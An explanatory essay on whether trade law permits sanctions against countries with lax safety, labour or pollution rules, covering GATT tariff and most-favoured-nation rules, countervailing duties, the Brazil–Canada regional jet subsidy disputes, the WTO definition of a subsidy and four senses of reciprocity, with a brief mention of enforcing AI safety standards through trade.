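# Trade sanctions for lax national standards and the problem of reciprocity

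## The question and the trade rules behind it

Trade sanctions for lax national standards are restrictions that one state puts on another's goods because the other state's rules on matters such as safety, labour and pollution are weak or unenforced. Trade law gives a state a clear right to respond to another's export subsidies, but almost no right to respond to weak regulation that covers a whole economy. An export subsidy is government support that a firm receives on condition that it exports. Proposals to enforce AI safety standards by restricting trade with lax jurisdictions face the same legal obstacle as other sanctions for weak regulation.

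Suppose a domestic manufacturer sells water pumps for 100 dollars each, 10 dollars of which pays for factory safety tests required by its country's law. Two foreign manufacturers offer an identical pump in the same market for 90 dollars. The first also tests its factory and has the same costs as the domestic manufacturer, but its government pays it 10 dollars for every pump it exports. The second receives no subsidy, but it saves 10 dollars per pump because its government does not require safety tests of any factory. The domestic manufacturer loses the same sale to either rival, yet the importing state may normally put a special duty on the subsidised pumps but not on those from the untested factory.

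The tests in this example concern the factory because the hard case is when the pumps are the same and only the rules where they are made differ. If the importing state feared that the pumps themselves were dangerous, it could require a test of every pump sold in its territory, including imports, as long as it treated imports no worse than domestic pumps.

### Tariff ceilings and equal treatment

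Governments negotiate trade rules and bring disputes about them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main rules on goods come from an older treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which came into force in 1948. Two obligations in that treaty matter most here (GATT, *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 1986).

One rule is the tariff ceiling. Under Article II, each state keeps a schedule that lists products and the highest ordinary customs duty it may charge on each. If the importing state has promised to charge at most 5 per cent on pumps, it can charge at most 4.50 dollars on a 90-dollar pump. A duty of 10 dollars would break the promise.

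The other rule is most-favoured-nation treatment. Under Article I, a state that gives an advantage to one country's product must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every other party. So the importing state could not charge a duty of 4.50 dollars on pumps from the lax state and 2 dollars on everyone else's, even though both duties are below the ceiling. It could raise the duty to 4.50 dollars for all, but the increase would also apply to pumps from countries that test their factories carefully.

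Article II exempts countervailing duties from the tariff ceiling, and Article VI defines a countervailing duty as a special duty that offsets a foreign subsidy. GATT has no matching exemption for a duty that offsets the costs a foreign government spares its producers by not regulating them. The importing state also cannot easily call the missing tests a subsidy, because a subsidy in the legal sense normally requires a financial contribution from a government.

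A state that breaks its ordinary obligations may still have an excuse. Article XX, the general exceptions, covers measures for ten purposes. These include measures necessary to protect public morals or human, animal or plant life or health, and measures relating to the products of prison labour or the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. A state that relies on Article XX must avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and must not use the exception to disguise protectionism. Making up for sales that domestic firms lose to cheaper rivals is not one of the ten purposes. Article XXI, the security exception, lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in connection with nuclear materials, the arms trade and military supply, or war and other emergencies in international relations.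 It also covers action under the United Nations Charter. These exceptions are why the pump example includes the word "normally". A government that wanted to keep out pumps from the untested factory would have to show that its measure served one of the listed purposes, and states have litigated hard over how far those purposes cover production abroad.

### Two ways to answer a subsidy

A countervailing duty and a countermeasure can both take the form of an extra charge on imports, but they differ in who decides and when.

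The importing state imposes a countervailing duty by itself, after its own investigation. The Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, one of the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, sets out the procedure and took effect in 1995. Usually, domestic pump makers apply in writing, with evidence of a subsidy, of injury to their industry, and of a causal link between the two. The firms that support the application must account for more than half the output of those that take a position, and for at least a quarter of all domestic output. The authorities then question the foreign producers, who get at least 30 days to reply, and normally finish the investigation within a year. They may charge a provisional duty after 60 days if their preliminary findings support it. If the final findings confirm subsidy and injury, the state may charge up to the amount of the subsidy per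 unit, here 10 dollars. If 6 dollars would be enough to remove the injury, the agreement recommends charging 6 but does not require this. The duty lapses after five years unless a review finds that subsidy and injury would probably continue or return.

Gulotty (2022) recounts in *WTO Subsidy Disciplines* that, in GATT's first decades, the United States drew complaints for charging countervailing duties under older legislation without first showing injury. He describes the duties as a legal and limited form of retaliation that governments hoped would keep subsidy disputes from escalating.

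A countermeasure comes at the end of a dispute between governments. The importing state first asks for consultations. If these fail, a panel hears the case, and if it finds an export subsidy, it recommends that the subsidising state withdraw the payment without delay. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which all WTO members sit, authorises a countermeasure only if that state fails to do so in the time allowed. The complainant may then restrict trade in ways that would otherwise break the rules. Article XXIII of GATT lets it suspend "concessions or other obligations", so the restriction need not fall on pumps, and the complainant might instead raise its duty on wine.

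A dispute can also address sales that the domestic pump maker loses in other countries, whereas a countervailing duty applies only to subsidised goods entering the importing state. In its *Trade Guide* to the agreement, the US Department of Commerce lists this as an advantage of disputes, but tells American firms that informal contacts and talks between governments can often bring a quicker and more practical solution. The Department also notes that a government complaining of an export subsidy need not prove that the subsidy harmed its industry. A state may pursue both remedies at once, but it may obtain only one for the same effect in its own market.

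Article XXIII also allows a state to complain that another's measure has nullified a benefit it had under GATT, "whether or not it conflicts" with any rule. Gulotty explains that this protects the value of a tariff bargain. A government that gets less access to a foreign market than its partner promised may withdraw some access to its own. The importing state could try this argument against a state with weak regulation. Its case would be stronger if the lax state had once required factory tests and repealed the law after the tariff bargain, because a state that never had such a law has not taken anything back.

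The dispute route no longer works reliably. Until 2019 a losing state could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose decision was final. The body has been unable to hear appeals since then because the United States blocked new appointments, arguing that it had exceeded its mandate. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused its support, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe had seen no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024, according to their *TIMELINE* (2026) of the reform talks on Trade β Blog.

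Governments still bring cases, with 55 by October 2026 according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). But a state that loses before a panel can lodge an appeal that nobody will hear. The United States did so in February 2026 after a panel ruled on US tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Such an appeal blocks adoption of the panel's report, and without adoption the WTO cannot authorise countermeasures. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration instead. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports 61 participating members and two resolved appeals, but the arrangement binds only those who join it.

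Governments can impose countervailing duties without WTO authorisation, so the breakdown of the WTO's appeal system leaves that remedy in place. But it weakens the check on abuse. A government that thinks a countervailing duty unfair can challenge it in the courts of the state that imposed it, as the agreement requires that state to allow. It can also go to a WTO panel, but if it wins, the other state may block the ruling with an appeal that cannot be heard.

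### Competitive harm and cross-border harm

The domestic pump maker suffers competitive harm, which is a loss to producers because foreign rivals have lower costs, whether a government pays part of those costs or spares the rivals from them. Particular firms and their workers bear this loss, but the country as a whole may not. If its buyers buy 1,000 pumps at 90 dollars instead of 100, they save 10,000 dollars. Hoekman and Nelson (2020), in *Rethinking International Subsidy Rules*, therefore distinguish three effects of a foreign policy: on a country's total welfare, on the division of income between the two countries, and on the division of income within the affected country.

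Economists long found it odd that governments object to foreign export subsidies, since the subsidising state's taxpayers are in effect paying for part of the importer's purchases. Gulotty gives the usual explanation, which is that a subsidy can shift profits from one country to another when competition is imperfect and firms earn above-normal profits. That may well be right, but saving 10 dollars on factory tests could also shift profits, at least within a single industry considered in isolation. The argument does not by itself give a reason to treat the two foreign pump makers differently.

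Trade law does recognize competitive harm. The Subsidies Agreement expressly lists "lost sales" among the effects that can support a complaint, but only when certain kinds of subsidy cause them. Sales lost because another country lacks a regulation have almost no legal weight.

Cross-border harm is physical, financial or security damage that one state's laxity causes inside another state, whether or not the two trade. Suppose that the untested factory stands on a river, that a tank bursts, and that the spill poisons drinking water across the border. A bank that fails abroad for want of supervision and takes foreign depositors' savings with it would be a financial case. The way to tell the two kinds of harm apart is to imagine that trade between the two countries stops. The pump maker no longer loses sales at home to the untested factory, but the town downstream is still in danger. (An accident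 that hurts only the factory's own workers is neither kind of harm, though people elsewhere may object to it on moral grounds.)

The distinction affects what a trade restriction can do. A 10-dollar duty on pumps from the lax state immediately lets the domestic firm compete on equal terms for the sales it lost, even if the lax state never changes its law. The duty helps the town only if the lax state changes its law or the factory's sales fall enough to reduce the risk. A tariff therefore works against cross-border harm mostly by putting pressure on the lax state, and how well it works depends on how much that state minds losing the trade. One factory can cause both harms, and a domestic industry that wants protection has a strong reason to emphasize the cross-border one.

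### Four meanings of reciprocity

Every state can subsidise its exporters or relax its rules. Arguments about whether one state may punish another for doing so soon turn to reciprocity, a word that covers at least four different ideas.

- *Equal availability* is the fact that every state could do what is complained of. The importing state could itself pay its pump makers 10 dollars for each pump they export, or repeal its testing law.
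- *Own compliance* is the condition that a state meet a standard before it punishes others for missing it. An importing state that let half its own factories skip their tests would fail this condition if it penalised pumps from the lax state.
- *Equal exposure* is the condition that a state accept the use against itself of the rule it uses against others. Having penalised foreign pumps over factory tests, the importing state would have to put up with a duty on its own tyres from a country with stricter fire regulations.
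- *Conditional compliance* is an arrangement in which a state's duty lasts only while the others keep theirs. Ten states might agree to test their factories on the understanding that each may stop if another stops.

People often confuse these senses of reciprocity, and the treaty's wording adds to the confusion. The preamble to GATT uses "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements" to mean an exchange of tariff cuts. This is closest to conditional compliance, and under Article XXVIII, if a state withdraws a tariff promise, its partners may withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions". Most-favoured-nation treatment, by contrast, is unconditional. The exception for natural resources requires a form of own compliance without mentioning reciprocity, since a state may rely on it only if it also restricts production or consumption at home. The Commerce Department's guide describes equal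 exposure when it warns American exporters that many countries have countervailing duty laws like those of the United States and may investigate them in turn.

In November 2026 the United States responded to Brazil's complaint about its new tariffs by offering, in the WTO's summary, to bring "greater fairness and reciprocity" to their trade. Reciprocity here could mean that Brazil should meet standards the United States itself meets, that the United States would accept similar duties on its own goods, or that it would lift the duties once Brazil changed its policies. A state can satisfy one of these and fail another. The importing state in the pump example might test all its own factories, which satisfies own compliance, but refuse to let anyone tax its tyres over fire safety. If the lax state replies that anyone is free to stop testing factories, it correctly describes a fourth sense, equal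 availability, but doesn't address the other three.

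## Export subsidies: Brazil and Canada's dispute over aircraft

Embraer of Brazil and Bombardier of Canada were the main competitors in regional jets when their governments began filing complaints against each other at the WTO in the 1990s. Airlines usually borrow to buy aircraft, and both governments made borrowing cheaper for foreign airlines that chose the home manufacturer. Each government won a case against the other, and arbitrators set the amount of trade that each could restrict in response. Canada argued that one of its loans had only matched an offer from Brazil, which makes the dispute the clearest legal test of whether a state may subsidise because its rival does.

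### The ban and its remedies

Article 3 of the Subsidies Agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exports or on the use of domestic goods instead of imports. A complainant must normally show that a subsidy is specific, meaning that it favours certain enterprises, industries or regions, but Article 2.3 treats every export subsidy as specific. A government that paid a bonus on all exports would therefore still break the ban.

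Article 4 governs the withdrawal of export subsidies and the countermeasures that may follow if a state misses the deadline. The countermeasures must be "appropriate", and under a footnote this term does not allow disproportionate ones.

Article 7 gives a weaker remedy against other subsidies. The complainant must prove that the subsidy harmed its interests, and the other state may keep the subsidy if it removes the harm. Any countermeasures must be "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects", so they can still be large if the harm is large. In the separate disputes over Airbus and Boeing, the United States was authorized to impose countermeasures of about US$7.5 billion a year on the European Union, according to International Trade Compliance Update (2019). A year later, as Kanaga Raja reported, arbitrators allowed the European Union almost US$4 billion a year against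 the United States.

Article 19.4 of the Subsidies Agreement caps countervailing duties at the amount of the subsidy. These duties could not help Canada when Embraer sold jets to American airlines, because the jets never entered Canada. Under Article 32.1, a state may take specific action against a foreign subsidy only in ways that GATT, as the agreement interprets it, allows. Canada could not simply have imposed a surcharge on Brazilian coffee to last until Brazil stopped supporting Embraer.

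### Brazil's interest payments

Canada complained in June 1996 about Brazil's export financing programme, PROEX, according to the WTO. When an airline borrowed from a bank to buy an Embraer jet, Brazil paid part of the interest for up to 15 years. In *Brazil – Export Financing Programme for Aircraft* (2000), the WTO's arbitrators put these payments at 3.8 per cent of the loan a year on older contracts and 2.5 per cent on newer ones. On a US$15 million loan, 3.8 per cent is US$570,000 a year at first, and less as the airline repays the loan.

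A panel found that the payments were export subsidies, and the Appellate Body left that finding in place. WTO members adopted the rulings on 20 August 1999, which gave Brazil 90 days, until 18 November, to withdraw the subsidy. On 19 November Brazil told the WTO that it would now lower an airline's interest rate only as far as a market benchmark. It argued that the agreement permitted this support because it gave Brazil's exporters no material advantage in credit terms. A compliance panel and the Appellate Body both held that Brazil had not proved this. The Appellate Body also ruled that Brazil could not keep funding payments it had promised airlines before the deadline.

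In May 2000, about two months before the Appellate Body ruled on Brazil's compliance, Canada asked for countermeasures of C$700 million a year. The arbitrators had to decide whether to measure the subsidy or the harm it did to Canada, a choice that greatly affected the amount. Brazil wanted them to count only sales that Bombardier might have won. It said Bombardier could have won 44 of the 942 Embraer jets on order but undelivered if the subsidy had ended on time. Applied to a yearly output of 168 jets, that ratio gave eight jets a year.

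The arbitrators instead counted every subsidised jet, whether or not Bombardier made a competing model. They reasoned that the purpose of Article 4 is to end export subsidies, so a countermeasure is appropriate if it induces the state to withdraw the subsidy. If the harm is much smaller than the subsidy, a countermeasure limited to the harm might not be enough to do so.

The arbitrators started from a projection that Embraer would deliver 338 ERJ-135 jets and 780 ERJ-145 jets between 2000 and 2005. For each model they took the price, the share of it that airlines borrowed, and Brazil's interest payments over the life of the loan. They subtracted the fee that banks charged for handling the payments and discounted the rest to its present value. The subsidy came to about US$405 million for the ERJ-135 and US$996 million for the ERJ-145, or US$1.4 billion in all. Dividing by six years and converting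 to Canadian dollars gave C$344.2 million a year. This was about half of what Canada had requested, partly because the arbitrators left out two models that Canada had included and accepted Brazil's evidence that the bank fees were high.

The WTO authorised countermeasures of that amount on 12 December 2000. According to a WTO summary of the case, Brazil then announced that it had revised PROEX again and eliminated the unlawful subsidy, but Canada challenged the new version too. Writing during the dispute, Sullivan reported in *Regional Jet Trade Wars* that the countermeasures had so far failed to bring Brazil into compliance.

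### Canada's loans

Brazil had meanwhile won its own case when a panel ruled against two Canadian programmes, as the WTO's Appellate Body recounts in *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft*. One was the Canada Account, through which the trade minister could have a government lender, the Export Development Corporation, finance deals in the national interest. The other, Technology Partnerships Canada, assisted the regional aircraft industry. WTO members adopted this ruling on the same day as the one against Brazil.

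The Government of Canada responded in November 1999 with its *Canada Account Policy Guideline*. It tied the account to an arrangement among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that limits how generous official export credit may be. Item (k) of the Subsidies Agreement's list of export subsidies makes an exception for credit that conforms to the arrangement's interest rate provisions. Lawyers call this exception a safe haven.

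In January 2001 Brazil opened a second case against Canada, according to the WTO. It challenged the financing of Bombardier sales to Air Wisconsin, Atlantic Coast Airlines, Comair, Kendell and Air Nostrum, as Howse and Neven note in their comment on the case, *Canada—Export Credits and Loan Guarantees for Regional Aircraft*. The panel found export subsidies in the sales to Air Wisconsin, Comair and Air Nostrum. The panel did not condemn the lending programmes themselves, because they allowed officials to subsidise exports but did not require them to. Canada had until 20 May 2002 to withdraw the subsidies, but said it would honour its commitment to Air Wisconsin, an American airline that had ordered 75 jets.

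Brazil asked for countermeasures of US$3.36 billion, its estimate of the value of the undelivered jets. The arbitrators rejected that amount in the WTO's *Canada – Export Credits and Loan Guarantees for Regional Aircraft* (2003). They did not believe Air Wisconsin would have switched to Embraer if Canada had withdrawn the loan in May 2002. The sum was also three to six times Brazil's yearly imports of goods from Canada. Per aircraft, it was 43 times what the earlier arbitrators had allowed Canada, although the subsidy per aircraft was only about 2.5 times as large.

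So the arbitrators used the amount of the subsidy again. They counted only the difference between what Air Wisconsin would pay on the loan and what it would pay on a comparable commercial loan, not the whole loan, as Brazil wanted. A Bombardier press release had valued the 75 jets at US$1.68 billion, or US$22.4 million each. Canada claimed that the airline had received a discount but offered to reveal the true price only to the arbitrators, not to Brazil, so they used the press release figure.

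The cheap loan was worth US$3,277,735 per jet at present value. At the deadline Bombardier still had 39 firm orders and 24 conditional ones to deliver, so the subsidy on all 63 jets came to US$206.5 million. Because Canada had said that it would not withdraw the subsidy, the arbitrators added 20 per cent to put more pressure on it, for a total of US$247.8 million. They admitted that they had no formula for the addition and that it might look symbolic. A countervailing duty could not have included it, because Article 19.4 caps the duty at the amount of the subsidy.

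### The matching defence

Canada said that it had lent to Air Wisconsin on generous terms because Embraer had offered the airline subsidised terms first. The OECD arrangement has provisions on matching another government's offer, so Canada argued that a matching loan fell within the safe haven. An earlier panel had said that matching was not one of the arrangement's interest rate provisions. Canada had not appealed, and it now dismissed the statement as an aside, made when no actual sale was in dispute.

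The 2002 panel examined whether the loan fell within the safe haven and concluded that it was a prohibited export subsidy, even though the panel had found that Embraer's original offer to Air Wisconsin was not on market terms either.

Canada repeated the argument before the WTO arbitrators, this time as a reason to halve the countermeasures. It said that it had acted in self-defence and had believed in good faith that matching was lawful. The arbitrators rejected both points. They said that even if Brazil had started the competition, a loan that matched its subsidy was still an export subsidy, which the rules are meant to eliminate. Canada "should not take the law into its own hands" when it could bring a complaint. Most governments that lose a case believed that they were complying, so a reduction for good faith would apply to nearly every case.

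Canada could point to a subsidised offer from a particular rival, and even that did not excuse its own subsidy. The argument from equal availability can therefore hardly succeed, since it relies only on the fact that every state could subsidise.

There is a fair case for Canada's position. It had waited four and a half years from its first complaint against PROEX to the authorisation of countermeasures, and an airline choosing between two jets will not wait that long. Bombardier had also delivered 12 of Air Wisconsin's jets before the deadline, and the arbitrators left these out of their calculation. Brazil raised this kind of problem when it asked for a larger award to deter "hit and run" subsidies, which a government can pay before anyone rules on them. The arbitrators replied that they could deal only with the subsidies the panel had condemned.

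But a right to match would be very hard to limit, because Brazil also claimed to be matching. It said PROEX offset an unfair advantage Canada already had in export finance. If each government could decide for itself that the other had started it, both could go on subsidising indefinitely, and the ban would have little effect.

The law does not completely rule out answering one subsidy with another. In the 2000 arbitration, Brazil agreed that Canada could have asked the WTO for permission to pay a counter-subsidy. Canada decided against it, and the WTO arbitrators pointed out that such a payment can hurt other countries whose firms make the same product. Canada could not, however, subsidise Bombardier without the WTO's permission.

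Brazil's own conduct affected how much it could claim. The arbitrators thought it wrong to compensate Brazil for a sale that Embraer had tried to win with an offer that was not on market terms. But they did not require a country to comply with the rules itself before taking countermeasures. Canada obtained its award after a panel had ruled against its own programmes, and Brazil obtained one after failing to withdraw PROEX on time. The arbitrators also used Brazil's treatment in 2000 as one test of what would be fair to Canada in 2003, which comes close to exposing both countries equally to countermeasures.

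### The economic case for and against the ban

Sykes (2003), in *The Economics of WTO Rules on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, repeats a joke among economists that a country receiving subsidised imports should "send a thank-you note to the embassy". In a competitive industry, buyers in the importing country gain more from the lower price than domestic producers lose. Buyers save on everything they would have bought anyway and can afford to buy more, while producers can limit their losses by moving into other work. This holds whether the price fell because of a subsidy or a better production method. The arbitrators estimated that Canadian taxpayers were giving an American airline more than US$3 million with each jet.

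Sykes allows for exceptions. A subsidised firm might drive out its rivals and then raise prices, or a subsidy might shift high profits from one country to another. He thinks these exceptions do not apply to most industries. Yet he supports the ban on export subsidies, at least outside agriculture.

Grossman and Sykes (2025), in *International Discipline of Government Subsidies*, argue that governments negotiate subsidy rules because one government's subsidy takes sales and profits from firms in another country, not because they want to stop each other from wasting money. When two exporters compete for sales in a third country, each government may have a reason to subsidise whatever the other does, and both may end up worse off than if neither had paid. A ban lets them both stop. The aircraft dispute fits this pattern well, since Brazil and Canada spent heavily competing for the same orders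 and much of the benefit went to foreign airlines.

The ban also protects the value of tariff bargains. Suppose Canada lowers one of its tariffs in exchange for a third country cutting its tariff on regional jets. If Brazil then subsidises Embraer's sales there, Canada has lowered its own tariff for access that it cannot use. Sykes argues that governments will make fewer such bargains if subsidies can easily undo them. Relaxed factory rules could undo a bargain in the same way.

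Sykes adds that an export subsidy is almost never the best way to solve a real economic problem. If firms do too little research, a government can subsidise research, whether or not the firms export the results. If an industry pays too much tax, the government can lower the tax. An export subsidy also uses tax revenue to move production from low-cost to high-cost firms.

One objection to the ban is that it helps exporters at the expense of their customers. Grossman and Sykes acknowledge that when two countries subsidise sales to the rest of the world, buyers there benefit. They also explain that firms with market power tend to produce too little and charge too much, and that a subsidy can correct this. Regional jets came mainly from two manufacturers, so subsidies may have brought prices closer to an efficient level. Whether that gain exceeded the cost of raising taxes to fund the subsidies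 is an empirical question that the arbitrators had no reason to answer.

Another objection is that the ban falls more heavily on poorer countries, since a state whose banks lend cheaply has less need to subsidise interest. The arbitrators deducted bank fees from Brazil's payments, and those fees partly reflected the risk that lenders saw in Brazil, which supports Brazil's claim that it was at a disadvantage. According to Sullivan, Brazil saw Canada's complaint as a serious threat to its ambition to become a "First World nation". The agreement gave developing countries extra time to phase out export subsidies, on conditions that Canada accused Brazil of breaking. The objection has some force, but it is a better argument for a longer transition or cheaper credit for poor countries than for a general right to subsidise exports.

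Sykes mainly criticizes countervailing duties and the rules on domestic subsidies. He thinks the world would probably be better off if states lost the general right to charge countervailing duties, because the duties deprive buyers in the importing country of cheap goods. Between 1980 and 1991, governments reported 128 definitive countervailing duties, and the United States imposed 110 of them. Grossman and Sykes suggest that such rules survive because the governments that write them care about who gains and loses and about their own political prospects, as well as about total national income.

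## Weak regulation and the legal definition of a subsidy

Unlike the governments of Brazil and Canada, which financed aircraft sales, the government of the country that makes the untested pumps has given its manufacturers no money. It has never required factory tests, which saves them 10 dollars a pump. A domestic pump maker who wants a countervailing duty on those pumps must show that this saving is a subsidy, and the claim fails the first part of the legal test.

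For almost fifty years GATT had no definition of a subsidy, and governments that imposed countervailing duties applied their own definitions. In 1995 the Subsidies Agreement replaced these with a three-part test. A government must make a financial contribution, the contribution must confer a benefit, and the resulting subsidy must be specific.

### Financial contribution, benefit and specificity

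Article 1 of the WTO agreement lists four forms of financial contribution. A government may transfer money or take on a possible liability, as with a grant, loan or loan guarantee. It may give up or fail to collect revenue that is "otherwise due". It may provide goods or services, other than general infrastructure, or buy goods. Or it may act through someone else, by paying into a fund or by entrusting or directing a private body to do any of these things. Income or price support, such as a guaranteed minimum price, can take the place of a financial contribution.

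The missing safety test fits none of these, because the lax state doesn't pay or provide anything. The test's absence most resembles uncollected revenue, but the 10 dollars would have gone to engineers and testing laboratories rather than the treasury, and the lax state's law doesn't require anyone to pay it.

Suppose another government does require tests and sends inspectors to do them at pump factories free of charge. It is providing a service that saves its pump makers the same 10 dollars, so an importing state may well be able to charge a duty on their pumps. Oddly, pumps from the factory that nobody tests would enter without one.

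A benefit exists when the recipient gets better terms than the market would offer. If a government lends at 3 per cent to a firm that banks would charge 7 per cent, the difference is the benefit. The untested factory has received no loan, payment or service whose terms an investigator could compare with the market's, although it does benefit in the ordinary sense of the word.

The subsidy must also be specific to certain enterprises, industries or regions. Under Article 2, it is not specific if eligibility is automatic and depends on neutral criteria, such as the number of employees. Investigators may also consider how a scheme works in practice, for instance when it is open to everyone but one industry receives most of the money. They must then take into account how diversified the economy is, since even an open scheme will have few users in a country with few industries.

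Article 2.2 adds that setting or changing generally applicable tax rates does not count as a specific subsidy. A state that cuts its tax on company profits from 30 to 10 per cent gives up a great deal of revenue and helps all its exporters, but other states are not allowed to impose countervailing duties in response. An economy-wide absence of safety tests would probably be exempt from these duties for the same reason, even if it somehow counted as a financial contribution.

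Narrower forms of laxity might pass the specificity test, such as exempting only pump factories or suspending tests only for goods made for export. The importing state would still have no financial contribution to complain of.

| What the exporting state does | Financial contribution | Specific | Duty possible if the imports cause injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 dollars for each exported pump | Yes | Yes, automatically | Yes |
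| Cuts the tax rate for all companies | Debatable | No | No |
| Requires no factory to be tested | No | No | No |
| Exempts only pump factories from tests | No | Probably | No |
| Tests pump factories free of charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires tests but leaves fines uncollected | Probably | Depends on who escapes them | Perhaps |

### Canada's challenge over export restraints

The closest a WTO panel has come to ruling on weak regulation is a case about export restraints, which are rules or taxes that limit exports of a product. If a state limits pineapple exports, for example, growers sell more fruit at home, the price there falls, and local juice makers pay less for it. The limit benefits the juice makers even though the government has spent nothing.

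Before 1995 the United States had imposed countervailing duties in several cases of this kind. In *United States – Measures Treating Export Restraints as Subsidies* (2001), a WTO panel examined Canada's claim that American law still required officials to treat export restraints as financial contributions. Janow and Staiger note in *US – Export Restraints* that this was one of a handful of WTO cases in which the complainant challenged a law as such rather than a particular use of it.

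The United States relied on the words "entrusts or directs". It argued that a grower who is barred from exporting may have no practical choice but to sell at home, so forbidding exports was "functionally equivalent" to ordering domestic sales. On this view, if investigators could show that the restraint had caused growers to supply local buyers, the government had directed private bodies to provide goods. Canada replied that growers had other choices, such as making juice themselves or going into another business.

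During the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the WTO, the United States had proposed a definition of a subsidy that covered essentially any government act that benefits producers. It made a narrower argument before the panel, but the panel thought that accepting this argument would have much the same result.

The panel's main objection was linguistic. It read "entrust or direct" to mean that a government must explicitly delegate a particular task to a particular party, or command that party to do it. A government that limits exports does neither for the juice makers. It intervenes in a market, and the result depends on how growers respond. The panel also doubted that a state's compliance with a treaty could depend on how private firms react.

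The panel then asked what else would become a subsidy if effects were enough. It imagined a state that puts a very high tariff on imported coal. Domestic steelmakers would then buy more coal from domestic mines, and the mines would get better terms. By the American reasoning, the government would have directed the steelmakers to buy coal, and the tariff would be a financial contribution to the mines. The United States answered that the requirements of benefit and specificity would exclude most such cases. The panel replied that these were separate requirements, and that if they alone determined what counted as a subsidy, the requirement of a financial contribution would be meaningless.

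The negotiating history also supported this reading. Before the Uruguay Round, the United States treated a measure as a subsidy if it was formal and enforceable and led directly to a discernible benefit, and other governments objected. In the talks, the United States proposed to define a subsidy as "any government action" or combination of actions that benefits a firm. Canada said that almost anything a government does could affect production and trade, so the definition needed an outer limit. The European Communities, Japan, India, Egypt, Switzerland and the Nordic countries also wanted to require a financial contribution or a transfer of public funds. An earlier group of experts had linked subsidies to the power to tax and spend, and its list of examples closely resembles the one in Article 1. The panel concluded that the negotiators had considered and rejected the American definition.

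Several negotiators wanted the definition of a subsidy to cover only measures that cost the government money, but the final text does not require such a cost. A state that lends at a profit can still subsidise the borrower if banks would have charged more.

The panel agreed with Canada about the definition but found that American law did not require officials to treat export restraints as subsidies, so the law itself could stand.

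Under the ruling, a government that orders growers to sell cheaply to juice makers gives a subsidy, but one that gets the same result by limiting exports does not. This is an obvious weakness, because governments can choose the second method. The panel answered that the agreement disciplines only subsidies as it defines them, not everything an economist might call a subsidy. Other rules cover part of the gap. A high coal tariff may break the state's tariff ceiling, and a separate GATT article covers export bans, but no similar provision covers lax safety rules.

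A missing safety test is further from the legal definition of a subsidy than an export restraint is. The government that limited pineapple exports at least acted, and growers did end up providing goods to someone, as the panel accepted. A state that never wrote a testing law has commanded nobody and provided nothing. The panel did confine its ruling to export restraints as Canada had described them. In a 2005 case about Korean memory chips, the Appellate Body took a somewhat broader view of what it means to entrust or direct, but it agreed that direction cannot be a mere by-product of regulation. It would therefore be strange if direction could result from a lack of regulation.

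### Reasons for the limit

Grossman and Sykes say that subsidy rules are meant to limit harm to other countries. This purpose does not explain why the rules cover only financial contributions, since relaxing a safety rule can also harm other countries. The usual explanations for this restriction vary in quality.

An advantage shared by a whole economy tends to cancel out. Suppose a dollar buys 10 of the lax state's crowns, and every exporter there saves a tenth of its costs because factories don't have to be tested. A pump that cost 1,000 crowns now costs 900, and its price abroad falls from 100 dollars to 90. Foreigners buy more of the country's goods and need more crowns to pay for them, so the crown rises. Once a dollar buys only 9 crowns, the pump costs 100 dollars again. If the government holds the exchange rate fixed, rising wages can have the same effect more slowly, as growing exporters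 compete for workers.

But safety rules do not cost every industry the same. Suppose that skipping tests saves pump makers a tenth of their costs and shirt makers nothing, and that the crown therefore rises only half as far, to 9.5 to the dollar. The pump now sells for about 95 dollars, and a crate of shirts that used to sell for 100 dollars sells for about 105. The pump maker keeps roughly half its advantage, while the shirt maker loses foreign customers. So lax rules work rather like a subsidy to dangerous and dirty industries at the expense of safe and clean ones.

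Sykes also doubts that general policies are neutral, calling the assumption "little more than deus ex machina". Public education, for example, makes labour cheaper for industries that need educated workers and may make it more expensive for those that do not. The exchange-rate argument also doesn't explain why export subsidies are banned, since a bonus on all exports would push up the currency too but is still unlawful. The argument is a fair reason to ignore a uniform advantage, but few advantages are uniform.

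A better reason is that there is no agreed baseline. We can't say that the lax state gives its pump makers 10 dollars without first saying what it ought to require. Sykes considers the natural benchmark for an economist, which is a market without government. He finds that nobody can observe such a market and that the idea may not even make sense, because large markets need a government to define property. Even by that benchmark, the lax state subsidises nobody, and the importing state burdens its own firms.

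If the importing state's law is the baseline instead, every country with weaker rules is subsidising its exporters. By the same test, any country with stricter rules can say that the importing state subsidises its own firms. Sykes discusses a third baseline, which is how most governments treat the industry. He thinks this comes closest to the popular idea of a level playing field, but doubts that governments tax and regulate similarly enough for the comparison to mean much. A poor country may also have good reasons to spend less on factory tests than a rich one, for instance if the same money would save more lives in clinics.

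This objection is much weaker if states have signed a treaty that sets a minimum standard, or if a state does not enforce its own testing law, because the treaty or law then provides the baseline.

Even with a baseline, someone has to measure the advantage, because a countervailing duty may not exceed the amount of the subsidy. Tests that cost 10 dollars a pump in the importing state might cost 3 dollars in the lax one, where engineers earn less. Some factories there may test anyway to satisfy their insurers. Their government may also burden them with high taxes or slow permits. Sykes thinks it is impossible in practice to work out the net effect of everything a government does to a firm.

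Yet subsidy investigators do not work out the net effect either. When they find a cheap loan, they count it in full and ignore the firm's other burdens. They also do not need perfect data. In the aircraft dispute, the arbitrators relied on delivery forecasts and a press release. Measuring the benefit of lax regulation therefore differs from measuring a subsidy only in degree, though the difference is large. Investigators can find a record of a payment, but they have to estimate an avoided cost by imagining how the firm would have behaved under a law that does not exist. And since no two countries have the same rules, domestic firms could ask for such an estimate for almost any import.

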